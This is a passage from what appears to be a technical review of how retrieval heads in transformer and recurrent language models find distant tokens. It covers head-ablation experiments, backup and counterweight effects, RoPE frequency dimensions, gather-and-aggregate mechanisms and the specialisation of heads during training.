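The result is clearest on the news articles, where removing random heads made almost no difference. The figures the paper gives as losses of 9.2% and 23.1% are differences in points between removing copying heads and removing random ones. The larger loss can't come from retrieval heads alone. Only 3 to 6% of heads pass the copying test at its usual threshold, so about 40 or more of the 100 heads removed were below it.

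The results for written reasoning are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues argue that a model must retrieve information from the question and earlier steps at each step of a solution, so it misses some of the conditions without its copying heads. In one example, the model left out the shoes when adding up the cost of shorts, trousers and shoes. However, removing 100 random heads also cut the GSM8K score by more than half. The additional loss from removing copying heads instead of random ones is about 12 points for 50 heads and 19 for 100. On MMLU with 100 heads removed, the additional loss is under five points, and the score is about what guessing among four options would give.

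When the model had to answer without written reasoning, removing either kind of head had little effect on its scores. The GSM8K result is uninformative because the model solved under 3% of the problems even with all its heads, so its score could hardly fall. The MMLU scores are better evidence. They stayed between 54.0 and 57.2 in every condition, which fits the view that the model answers such questions from knowledge stored in its weights.

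Removing retrieval heads does harm direct answers when the information has to come from the prompt. When Li and colleagues removed these heads from Qwen3-VL-8B, average accuracy on four benchmarks of reasoning about images and diagrams fell by 24.3 points for direct answers and 38.8 points with a chain of thought. They suggest that the model has to retrieve information from the image repeatedly as it writes out its reasoning, but note that a longer answer also gives a damaged model more chances to make a mistake. Answer length could also explain why removing random heads hurt performance in Wu and colleagues' mathematics test.

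On questions about long documents, removing retrieval heads lowered scores much more than removing random heads did. On one benchmark, the score fell from 48.2% to 5.7% with retrieval heads removed and to 32.2% with random heads removed. On another, about slides, it fell from 71.2% to 8.9% with retrieval heads removed and to 52.6% with random heads removed.

### From incomplete answers to invention

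As Wu and colleagues removed more heads, the model's errors changed in a regular order. Its answers first became incomplete, typically once the heads with scores above 0.4 were gone. For example, one needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park in sunny weather as San Francisco's best activity, and the model might mention the park and the sunshine but leave out the sandwich. With more heads gone, it began to invent fluent, plausible answers that had no basis in the text, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

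If different heads copy different parts of the needle, we would expect incomplete answers, because the remaining heads retrieve only some of the words and the model fills the gaps with likely ones. Wu and colleagues describe the heads as compensating for one another in this sense, since the model still recalls part of the needle when some heads are removed.

Models with all their heads make errors too. Sometimes the retrieval heads attend to the wrong passage, and the model repeats irrelevant text. Other times the model invents an answer while the retrieval heads attend mostly to the first tokens, the usual attention sink. So when a model invents an answer, its retrieval heads tend to be inactive, whether or not researchers switched them off. This does not prove that the inactive heads caused the error, but it suggests that the removal tests reproduce a failure that also happens naturally.

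Late-stage failures include claiming that information is missing, as well as inventing it. With its retrieval heads removed, Qwen3-VL-8B sometimes replied that it lacked the information to solve a problem, although the diagram it needed was in the prompt.

Removing copying heads also impairs the model's use of nearby text. Wu and colleagues asked a model to paraphrase one sentence in its prompt about an invented forest called Lunthera. The model produced a reasonable paraphrase with 100 random heads removed, but with 100 copying heads removed it changed the forest's name and lost most of the content. The copying heads seem to carry specific content from the context at any distance. Their role is easier to see in long texts because the model can't rely on nearby words instead.

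### Whole-head removal in OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5

In 2026 Bayram repeated Wu and colleagues' removal test on other models, using the passphrase needles and the quick detector in texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. An answer counted as correct only if all five characters were right.

| Model | Heads removed | Recall with all heads | Without retrieval heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
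| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The contrast with random heads is sharper than in Wu and colleagues' tests, partly because an answer counts as correct only if all five characters are right. If errors at the five characters were independent, a recall of 0.58 would mean about 90% accuracy on each character, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The model might therefore have lost much less of its ability to copy than the drop suggests. The scoring can also hide small effects of removing random heads, because the model can become less certain of the characters and still get all five right.

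It is unclear why Qwen kept more than half of its recall. The quick detector may have missed heads that recall depends on, since its list for Qwen differed a good deal from the stricter one. The remaining heads may also have taken over retrieval. Some of OLMo's collapse could reflect damage beyond retrieval, because the random heads came from anywhere in the model and Bayram did not measure perplexity with whole heads removed. That is less likely given that OLMo still scored perfectly with 87 random heads removed.

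### Backup heads

The main objection to removal tests is that another head may compensate for the removed one, an objection that also applied to the pruning studies. The best-studied case comes from a short-range task in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Given *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*, the model should continue with *Mary*, the indirect object. Researchers measure success by the margin, the logit of *Mary* minus the logit of *John*.

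*Interpretability in the Wild* identified three heads, called name movers, that attend from the last word to *Mary* and copy the name to the output. *MURANO* (2026) reports that these heads put 0.81, 0.74 and 0.46 of their attention on the right name. Swapping a head's output for its output on an altered prompt lowered the margin most for these three heads. Yet replacing all three with their average outputs slightly raised the margin, from 3.48 to 3.52, so by that test alone, retrieval does not depend on them.

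Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found something similar with their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name mover heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight other heads, known as backup name movers, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Removing heads one at a time can miss heads that retrieval depends on. In an invented example, heads A and B can each supply the answer, but B does so only when A is missing, and head C is irrelevant. Removing any one of the three leaves retrieval intact, while removing A and B together breaks it.

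| Heads removed | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 4 |
| C | 4 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 4 |

Removing one head at a time makes all three look useless. To tell B from C, we have to remove A first and then compare what happens when each of the others goes. Gong and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. If $S$ is the set of heads already removed and $u$ is a candidate, the score is

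$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u),$$

where $\delta z_u$ is the change in the next-token logits when $u$ is removed from the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change when $u$ is removed after $S$. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change as the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's next-token probabilities and averaged over prompts. In the example, B has no effect at first and a large effect once A is gone, so its score is high. C scores zero.

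Gong and colleagues prove that scores computed from each head in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head. In GPT-2 small, the best such score ranked a backup above another head 66.5% of the time, while their score, which involves removing some heads first, did so 94.1% of the time. This result depended on which heads they removed. When they instead removed sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, chosen from 5,000 random sets, their score ranked the backup higher only 40% of the time, no better than chance.

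They also tested whether the heads they found sustain the answer. After removing the name movers, they fixed the outputs of the top eight candidate heads at their values in the intact model, so that these heads could not adjust. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the result for random heads varied widely between runs.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses a similar idea to build a list of retrieval heads, adding one at a time. It measures each candidate with all the previously chosen heads switched off, so a head that duplicates an earlier one can still be identified. To test whether a head is sufficient as well as necessary, it inserts the head's output from a retrieval prompt into a prompt that doesn't ask for the information and measures whether the answer becomes more likely.

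Gong and colleagues tested their method mainly on short prompts, and on heads that continue repeated patterns in eight other models. It is less well established whether long-range retrieval has dormant backups of the same kind. The clearest sign is that Lin and colleagues saw some heads begin to copy only after others were removed, but too few to preserve the answer.

### Counterweights in the intact model

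Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair does not require a backup head that switches on when another fails. Suppose one head adds 3 to the margin and a later component, which they call a counterweight, always subtracts a third of whatever that head adds, leaving a net contribution of 2. Removing the head takes away 3, but the counterweight then has nothing to subtract, so the margin falls by only 2. The model appears to have repaired a third of the damage, although the counterweight has followed the same rule throughout.

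A switch and a counterweight look the same if the head is either fully on or fully off, so the group weakened the signal gradually. They used pairs of true and false statements and a dose $\lambda$ that is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the difference between true and false is gone, and −1 when the signal is that of the opposite statement. They found that the contribution of a later component $r$ to the answer's margin is close to a straight line:

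$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ marks a counterweight. A component that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise. Across four models, 68 of 81 tested components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well. Most of these components are much smaller than heads, often single neurons, and the main experiments cover only one true-or-false task. In the name-moving task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

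*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) gives figures that fit this account. GPT-2 small also has two "negative" name movers, which make the right name less likely. Replacing these two with their averages raised the margin by 2.27. Also replacing the three name movers lowered it by about 2.1, to 0.14 above its original level. In other experiments, which left the negative heads in place, removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.3 or less. The negative heads therefore seem to hide much of the name movers' contribution.

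The two accounts conflict less than their names suggest. Under Ahmad and colleagues' definition, a counterweight can help the answer in the intact model if it helps more as the main signal weakens. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' contribution grew step by step as they removed more name movers, which fits a proportional response. Their freezing experiment can't distinguish the two accounts, because holding a counterweight at its original output would preserve its opposition and so would also lower the margin.

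### How removal can understate or overstate a head's role

A head with a backup may do essential work in the intact model even though removing it doesn't lower performance. If the head has a counterweight instead, the drop in performance correctly measures its net value to the answer but understates its own contribution. In both cases, little or no drop is weak evidence that the head is unimportant, especially if researchers removed only that head.

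Compensation by other heads does much less to weaken the evidence from a large drop. OLMo-2's recall fell to zero despite any compensation from its other heads. With a drop this large, removal may instead overstate the heads' role by putting the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

On the dose scale, zeroing a component can move its activation far beyond its natural values. If the activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false partner, the midpoint is 5. Setting the activation to 5 removes the signal, and setting it to 4 reverses it. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −5, five times as far from the midpoint as either natural value. For a pair with activations of 5.1 and 4.9, zeroing gives a dose of −50. Replacing the activation with an average usually keeps it closer to the midpoint, but the dose still varies between pairs.

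Zero may be a fairly natural value for retrieval heads, because a head that attends to the attention sink already adds almost nothing. If a head's activation is 6 with a needle in the text and about 0 without one, zeroing it gives a dose of −1, which is the state without a needle. Many local heads add something at almost every token, so zeroing them could be more disruptive. This may partly explain why removing random heads did so much harm in the mathematics test. If so, the measured gap between copying and random heads is an underestimate. The argument is weaker for heads that also do things other than retrieval, and for removing dozens of heads at once.

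Li and colleagues avoided most of this problem by leaving 58 retrieval heads running in Qwen3-VL-8B and blocking only their attention from the question and answer to the needle. Text retrieval fell from 100% to 20.6%, and image retrieval fell from 55% to zero. The heads could still do everything else, so general damage is unlikely to explain these drops. This method works only when researchers know exactly where the evidence is, so for ordinary documents they usually have to remove whole heads.

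## How a single head finds a distant token

To pick a single token out of 100,000, a head's query has to match that token's key much better than any other. If one key scores $s$ higher than each of $N$ others, the softmax gives it a weight of $e^s/(e^s+N)$. With 100,000 other tokens, a lead of 11.5 gives the matching token half of the head's attention, and a lead of 13.7 gives it 90%. To keep the same weight, the lead has to grow by only 2.3 each time the text becomes ten times longer, so one head can be enough. The head also has to maintain this lead under RoPE, which changes the score of two matching tokens as the distance between them changes.

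### How RoPE makes the score depend on distance

RoPE splits a 128-dimensional query or key into 64 pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. In pair $i$, a query at position $m$ turns by $m\theta_i$ and a key at position $n$ turns by $n\theta_i$. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the score, before the usual scaling, is

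$$q_m \cdot k_n = \sum_{i=0}^{63} |q_i|\,|k_i| \cos\big(\varphi_i + (m-n)\,\theta_i\big),$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation. The positions enter only through the distance $m-n$. Each pair has its own speed, set by a base $b$, and completes a full turn after $\lambda_i$ tokens:

$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/128}, \qquad \lambda_i = 2\pi\, b^{2i/128}.$$

Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2-7B use a base of 500,000, so the fastest pair, $i=0$, turns once every $2\pi$ (about 6) tokens, and pair 32 turns once every $2\pi\sqrt{500{,}000}$ (about 4,400) tokens. The table shows what five of the pairs add to the score if the two arrows have length 1 and point the same way before rotation.

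| Pair | Tokens per turn | 3,000 tokens apart | 3,003 tokens apart | 30,000 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | −0.98 | 0.93 | −0.60 |
| 16 | 167 | 0.96 | 0.99 | −0.94 |
| 32 | 4,400 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.01 |
| 48 | 118,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| 63 | 2.6 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving the target by three tokens changes the fastest pair's contribution from strongly negative to strongly positive. A head could correct for this if the distance were always the same, but the target can be at any distance. Over many possible distances, the fast pairs help about as often as they hurt. Only pairs that have barely turned contribute positively every time, and there are fewer of them as the distance grows. In Mistral-7B, which has 64 pairs and a base of one million, Oskin counts 39 pairs that have turned by less than about one radian (57 degrees) at 200 tokens, 26 at 3,000 and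 15 at 32,000.

RoPE allows an attention head to read from nearby or distant tokens. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes the attention weight largest at exactly that distance. RoPE's designers argued that it makes attention fade with distance, which might seem to explain why most heads read locally. The paper shows that this holds for queries and keys that already point the same way, but not in general. For random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance.

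### Fast pairs for position, slow pairs for content

A previous-token head can use the fast pairs well because its target is always one position back. In the construction that Barbero and colleagues describe, every key has the same arrow, and the query's arrow is turned to line up with the key one position back. In the fastest pair, the keys on either side of that key are 57 degrees out of line and score lower. The scores depend on relative position, not content. The group found such heads in Gemma 7B, and *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that previous-token heads in Llama also rely mainly on high frequencies.

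Most of Gemma's heads instead rely mainly on the dimension pairs that RoPE rotates slowly. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of the query and key vectors within each pair, which limits how much the pair can add to the attention score. The slow pairs had much longer vectors in every layer, though the first and last layers also made some use of fast pairs. Value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern, so RoPE is the likely cause.

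*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) defines positional and content-based behaviour mathematically and proves that a head can't have both. In a one-head model, access to low frequencies let the head do well on content tasks, and the researchers could change which tasks it solved by controlling which frequencies it could use. *AdaRoPE* (2026) adds that the useful frequencies depend on how far away the target token is. In its small retrieval task, a head with standard RoPE left most of its dimensions almost unused, while a head that could learn its own frequencies used all its dimensions and was more accurate.

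Slow pairs also have a limited range. With the original base of 10,000, the slowest pair turns once in about 54,000 tokens, so a perfect match 27,000 tokens away is half a turn off and counts fully against the target. Raising the base increases this distance, which may be why it helps with long texts. Barbero and colleagues prove that no rotating pair can carry content reliably over unlimited distances. They therefore left the slowest pairs unrotated, which improved models with 2 billion parameters.

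### Disabling the slow dimensions

In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) tested whether retrieval depends on the slow dimensions. They first trained a single head to look up values by key from random subsets of a list. With RoPE, the head learned small weights for its fastest dimensions. Removing those dimensions hardly changed the error, while removing the slowest ones raised it sharply. Without RoPE, neither effect appeared.

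They then gave three language models questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. They selected heads that directed more than half their attention from the question and answer to the documents, leaving out the start token, and masked some of the 128 dimensions in those heads. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Nothing masked | Fastest 16 | Fastest 32 | Slowest 16 | Slowest 32 |
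|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 19.9 | 0.6 |

Masking the slowest 16 dimensions hurt Llama more when the answer was farther from the question. Accuracy was 13.8% when the answer was in the first document and 52.0% when it was in the last, right next to the question. The pattern was weaker in OLMo. Qwen's accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was, so its slow dimensions must do more than long-range matching.

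In 2026, Bayram zeroed dimensions in the 30 highest-scoring of about 84 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B and measured recall of a passphrase in 4,096-token texts. Bayram also added two controls that Chiang and Yogatama had not used, masking random dimensions and masking the same dimensions in other heads.

| Dimensions zeroed per head | Recall, slowest dimensions | Recall, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
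| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Zeroing the fastest 16 dimensions left recall at 1.00, and so did zeroing the slowest 16 in an equal number of other heads from the same layers. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 2.17 to 2.19. These controls used 16 dimensions, where the effect is small, so they don't rule out wider damage from zeroing 32. The results were less clear-cut in Qwen2.5-7B. Zeroing the slowest 16 dimensions in retrieval heads cut recall to 0.31, while doing so in other heads cut it to 0.92. Perplexity rose by 10%.

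Zeroing the slow dimensions in too few heads can have no effect on recall, as happened in Mistral-7B. Zeroing 16 dimensions in a single OLMo head also changed nothing. In Qwen2.5-14B, recall fell by 0.045 when the slow dimensions were zeroed in 30 of the 101 listed heads, by 0.585 with 51 heads and by 0.975 with all 101. When Bayram zeroed them in half of each model's listed heads, recall fell in all five models tested, by between 0.125 and 0.72.

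The size of a dimension's weights was a poor guide to its importance. Zeroing the 16 dimensions with the largest query weights left OLMo's recall at 1.00. The arrow lengths in Gemma are therefore weaker evidence of a dimension's importance than the removal tests.

The slow dimensions seem to encode content, although Bayram describes them as encoding long-range position. The slowest 32 dimensions in OLMo-2 are pairs 48 to 63. Pair 48, the fastest of these, turns by less than 13 degrees over 4,096 tokens, so these pairs carry very little information about where a token is. They can, however, compare a query with a key almost as if RoPE were absent.

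An experiment by Oskin supports this reading. Oskin edited the stored positions of distant keys in Mistral-7B in 25 ways, including one that put them all at a single position, and the model still retrieved all 7,500 planted codes. Retrieval did get worse when positions went beyond the trained range of 32,000 tokens, with a success rate of 96% when the code was moved to 60,000 tokens away and 21% at 100,000.

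### How few dimensions the search needs

The 15 slowest-rotating of Mistral's 64 pairs supply 59% of the score between a query and a distant key, compared with 23% if all pairs contributed equally. Oskin kept only those 15 pairs in every key more than 1,024 tokens back, and the model still retrieved all 38 planted codes. When the text also contained two similar codes, keeping 15 pairs gave 14 correct answers out of 16, and keeping 22 gave all 16. Keeping only the 15 fastest pairs gave no correct answers out of 30, but the comparison is unfair because this change also cut the attention sink's share of attention from 46% to 0.05%, which broke the whole model.

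Zhou and colleagues let training find a small set of dimensions. For each retrieval head in a Qwen3 model, they learned two matrices, $W^Q$ and $W^K$, that compress the 128-dimensional query and key to 16 numbers each before RoPE rotates them. The relevance of token $n$ to token $m$ is then

$$s(m,n) = (W^Q q_m) \cdot (W^K k_n).$$

Training the matrices to reproduce the head's full attention pattern took about 600 steps and 4,096 parameters per head. Sixteen dimensions reportedly recover over 90% of the relevant tokens.

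Using fewer than 16 dimensions worked less well, and using more did not help. In a 128,000-token text, the method had to keep about 49,000 tokens to cover 90% of one head's attention with 16 dimensions, compared with 89,000 with four and 55,000 with 32. That head spreads its attention unusually widely, since another retrieval head needed only 42 tokens in a text of the same length.

This result shows that a simple comparison of content, with no information about distance, can locate most of what a retrieval head attends to. It doesn't test the slow pairs directly, because the 16 learned dimensions are mixtures of all 128. The system also uses these 16 dimensions only to choose tokens, then computes attention to those tokens with the full query and key.

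### How the order of words survives

If distant matching ignores position, it is unclear how a model can copy a seven-digit code in the right order. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) analyses this difficulty for a single head in a single layer. When the attention score is stable enough to keep favouring certain content over long distances, a shift of one token changes it too little to tell neighbouring positions apart. Under the paper's conditions, a head can't both keep its content preference and distinguish neighbouring positions beyond a certain text length.

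A model with many layers can get around this by recording the order of the digits early. As the model processes the code, previous-token heads in the first layers can add information about the preceding tokens to each digit's vector, as in the first step of an induction head. A later head can then search for "the digit that follows 4, 0, 7" by content alone.

Two of Oskin's results fit this account. Mistral still read the codes in order when all their digits had the same position. But when Oskin gave every digit of a code the same key, the model read none of the 16 codes, even though 70% to 99% of the distant attention still went to the right passage. Finding the passage and finding the next digit are therefore separate tasks, and the second needs keys that differ from digit to digit.

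Oskin used the model's weights to identify the heads that write this information. Of 248 heads whose keys carry signals from earlier heads, 167 had their strongest source in the first two layers. Those source heads put an average of 0.49 of their attention on the previous token, compared with 0.018 for heads in general. Oskin did not switch these source heads off, so their role in recording order is an inference.

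### Matching by word or by description

A content match could depend on a shared word or a shared meaning, such as matching a question about a pet to a passage about a cat. Oskin tested both by planting codes for several items and asking for one item's code, using either the item's name or a description that shared no content word with it. Three other codes in the same format served as decoys. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The prompts with descriptions also included one worked example.

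| Question and distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens | 95.1 | 88.9 | 98.8 |
| Description, 3,000 | 71.6 | 60.5 | 97.5 |
| Description, 5,000 | 63.0 | 44.4 | 84.0 |
| Description, 10,000 | – | 28.4 | 97.5 |
| Description, 20,000 | – | 17.3 | 75.3 |
| Description, far | 7.4 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Name, far | 88.9 | 93.8 | 93.9 |

"Far" means 32,000 tokens for Mistral and 128,000 for the Llama models. The larger model can use descriptions to find items over longer distances, but it failed completely at the far distance, even though it could still find the item there by name. The models could identify which item the description meant. When they wrote its name first, Mistral's correct answers rose from 9 to 56 out of 81, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 13 to 61. The written name could then match the distant passage.

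Competition from other tokens might explain part of the decline. A description probably matches less closely than a repeated word, so its lead over other tokens is smaller. A lead of 8 gives the matching token 75% of a head's attention among 1,000 other tokens, but only 2% among 128,000. Competition can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap remained when Oskin moved the passage to just beyond the most recent 8,000 tokens, where fewer tokens competed for attention. Mistral then answered 24 of 25 questions that named the item and only one of 25 that described it.

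Some heads also appear to retrieve by meaning. Zhou and colleagues show a retrieval head that attends from *Galápagos* to related words across a long passage. Oskin's reader heads in Mistral don't simply match the longest repeated phrase. In about a tenth of the cases where their rule made a prediction, the heads were right and the longest repeated phrase pointed to the wrong place. In nearly 80% of those cases, the words just before the two occurrences had nothing in common. After *said the*, for example, the heads attended to *said my convict to the sergeant*, hundreds of tokens earlier. Oskin also cites ablation work by Feucht and colleagues that separates a route for copying exact words from a route that carries meaning across paraphrase and translation.

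These findings conflict less than they seem to. The reader heads still attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, such as *the*, often only a short distance back, and use the wider content to choose between occurrences. Gema and colleagues' heads for non-literal answers operated in texts of at most 5,000 tokens, a range in which Oskin's models could often use descriptions too. And a head that spreads its attention over words related to *Galápagos* may not be able to single out one passage among decoys. The evidence for retrieval by meaning is good at short range, but at 32,000 tokens and beyond a shared word seems nearly essential, at least when the text contains several similar passages. Oskin's long-range tests cover three models and one kind of question, so newer models may do better.

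It also matters whether the model can attend to the passage when it processes the shared word. Oskin hid the passage from all tokens before a chosen point in the question. With three decoys present, Mistral answered all eight questions when the item's name could attend to the passage, but only three or four when only the tokens after the name could. Without decoys, hiding the passage until after the name led to one or two fewer correct answers out of 16. So when there are decoys, the model picks out the passage while it is still processing the question, and later heads use that choice.

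### Gather-and-aggregate heads

Retrieval often takes more than one head, with one preparing the information and another fetching it. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe such a division of labour in multiple-choice questions from MMLU. One question asks for the central node of a type of wireless network and offers *WPA*, *Access Point*, *WAP* and *Access Port* as options A to D. Llama-3.1-8B picks the letter in two steps:

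1. In layer 16, a gather head attends from the line break at the end of each option to the tokens of that option and collects their content there. The line break after *B. Access Point* now represents the whole option, including its letter.
2. In layer 17, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to the four line breaks, gives the most weight to the one for the right option, and passes on its content. The model can then output *B*.

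Dividing retrieval between a gather head and an aggregate head helps explain how a few long-range heads can be enough. The gather head reads only a few tokens back, so a local head can do the gathering, and the aggregate head needs to compare only one vector per option. If the same arrangement holds in long documents, local heads summarise each passage as the model reads it, and only the final step needs a long-range head. But the MMLU prompts are short, so they don't test this directly.

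To measure how much depends on the two heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of the model until its MMLU score was about to collapse. With 18 of its 32 layers left, the model still scored 66% on MMLU, although its average on tests of general knowledge had dropped to 39%. They then removed every head in the last two remaining layers except one gather head and one aggregate head, and the MMLU score stayed at 66%. Removing either of those two heads lowered it to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

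The drop is so complete partly because the experiment had already removed any possible backups in those layers and all later ones. The intact model depends less on each head. Bick and colleagues gave it lists of 20 words, each paired with a number, and asked for the number paired with one of the words. It got 85.6% right with all its heads, 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. The aggregate head mattered more as the lists grew longer.

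Even on this task, it is not settled which heads matter most. When the group removed each head in Llama-3.1-8B in turn, neither of the two MMLU heads ranked among the 50 most important. Removing the top-ranked head, in layer 12, cut accuracy to 42%. The group also reports that the measured effects depend on whether the prompt ends with a space. With the space, they needed much longer lists to see similar effects from single heads. So the two-step mechanism is better established than the claim that one particular pair of heads carries it out for all tasks.

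Removing larger groups of heads gives more stable results. Removing the 20 heads that mattered most for the word lists lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 68.1% to 38.1% on MMLU and from 27.3% to 9.4% on school mathematics, but its average on the knowledge tests fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%.

### The same division in recurrent models

Bick and colleagues found gather and aggregate heads in recurrent models too. These models have no KV cache, so they can't look back at an earlier token directly. Instead, they compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory and update it with each token. The researchers cut down two of these models in the same way as Llama, keeping only a few heads in the last two layers. Falcon-Mamba-7B has thousands of small channels instead of ordinary heads. The table gives MMLU scores in percent.

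| Model | Heads kept (gather, aggregate) | Both kinds on | Gather off | Aggregate off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1, 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B (recurrent) | 1, 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B (recurrent) | 4, 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Retrieval is also concentrated in a few heads in models without attention, such as Llamba and Falcon-Mamba, but less sharply than in transformers. These models still score well above chance when one kind of head is switched off, and they need more heads for the same task. Their heads also spread over neighbouring tokens instead of selecting a single one. Removing 30 retrieval heads from the full Llamba-8B lowered its MMLU score only from 60.7% to 58.1%, while in Llama-3.1-8B the score fell from 68.1% to 38.7%. Falcon-Mamba is stronger evidence than Llamba that the mechanism arises without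 attention, because Llamba was trained to imitate Llama and has its gather and aggregate heads in the same two layers as Llama.

A single sharp attention head can substantially improve a model's score. Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to copy the matching layer of Llama. It nearly equalled Llama on the knowledge tests (64% against 69%) but scored only 33% on MMLU. Replacing one head in layer 17 with Llama's original aggregate head raised the MMLU score to 44%, and replacing a second brought it to 50%. Replacing other whole layers mostly had little effect or lowered the score.

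## Why heads that start out alike come to divide the work

A transformer's design does not assign retrieval to any particular head. Several groups have studied how heads can come to divide the work, using models small enough to describe with equations. In these models, all heads first learn the pattern that improves prediction most, and they begin to differ only later, when they learn weaker patterns. Applying this to language models requires assuming that nearby tokens supply the strong pattern and distant tokens a weaker one.

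### Two identical heads

Suppose two heads in a layer have the same weights. They attend to the same tokens and add the same vector to the residual stream, so changing a weight in one head affects the error as much as changing the matching weight in the other. Training therefore gives both heads the same update at every step, and they stay identical. Random batches of text don't separate them, because both heads process the same batch. They can separate only if their starting weights differ or if noise affects each head separately, such as noise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

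A small invented example shows what identical heads miss. A text has two tokens. The near one carries a random number $n$ and the far one carries an independent random number $f$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model has two heads and must output $2n$ and $f$. Each head averages the two numbers, weighted by its attention to each token, and multiplies that average by a separate weight for each output. The model then adds the two heads' results. The error in the table is half the mean squared error.

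| State | Head A | Head B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | attention split evenly, output weights 0 and 0 | same as A | 2.5 |
| After training with identical heads | near token, output weights 1 and 0 | same as A | 0.5 |
| Divided work | near token, output weights 2 and 0 | far token, output weights 0 and 1 | 0 |

Two identical heads work like one head with doubled output weights. That head sends the same mix of $n$ and $f$ to both outputs, so it can't supply only $n$ to one and only $f$ to the other. The best it can do is produce $2n$ and ignore $f$.

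The first two updates show why both heads come to attend more to the near token. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update raises each head's output weights to 0.1 and 0.05. It leaves attention unchanged, because attention has no effect on the error while the output weights are zero. At the second update, extra attention on the near token lowers the error five times as fast as extra attention on the far token (0.19 against 0.04). Attention therefore shifts to the near token in both heads, which makes a larger weight for $2n$ more useful.

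Suppose head B started with slightly more attention on the far token. Once the heads have learned $2n$, the remaining error comes from $f$, and B gets a slightly larger update towards $f$. While its attention is shifting, B still reads mostly the near token, so it adds some $n$ to the second output, where it doesn't belong. If B has 10% of its attention on the far token and output weights of 1 and 0.4, it adds $0.36n$ there. Head A can cancel this with a weight of −0.36, and it raises its first weight from 1 to 1.1 to replace the part of $2n$ that B no longer supplies. By the end, A's weights are 2 and 0.

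The difference between two nearly identical heads tends to grow by a constant factor per step, so the starting difference has only a weak effect on when they split. If the difference doubles every 50 steps, it takes about 500 steps to grow from 0.001 to 1, and about 1,000 to grow from 0.000001 to 1.

### Three heads and three groups of tokens

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, watched this process in small transformers. They generated training sequences in which each new token depends on the previous twelve, in three groups of four:

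$$x_t \sim \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{3} A_k \sum_{i \in I(k)} \tfrac{1}{4}\, x_{t-i}\Big).$$

Each $x$ is a vector representing one of 50 possible tokens. The group $I(1)$ contains the four most recent positions, $I(2)$ the four before those, and $I(3)$ the next four back. The matrices $A_k$ are random, with scales of 28.9, 17 and 10, so the nearest group has the most influence on the next token and the farthest group the least. One head can handle one group by averaging its four tokens and applying the matching matrix, so a one-layer transformer with three heads has exactly enough heads for the three groups.

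| Training step | Where the three heads attend |
|---|---|
| 0 | all three evenly over the whole sequence |
| 60 | all three on the nearest group, with a little attention on the middle group |
| 300 | two on the nearest group, one on the middle group |
| 1,000 | one on each group |

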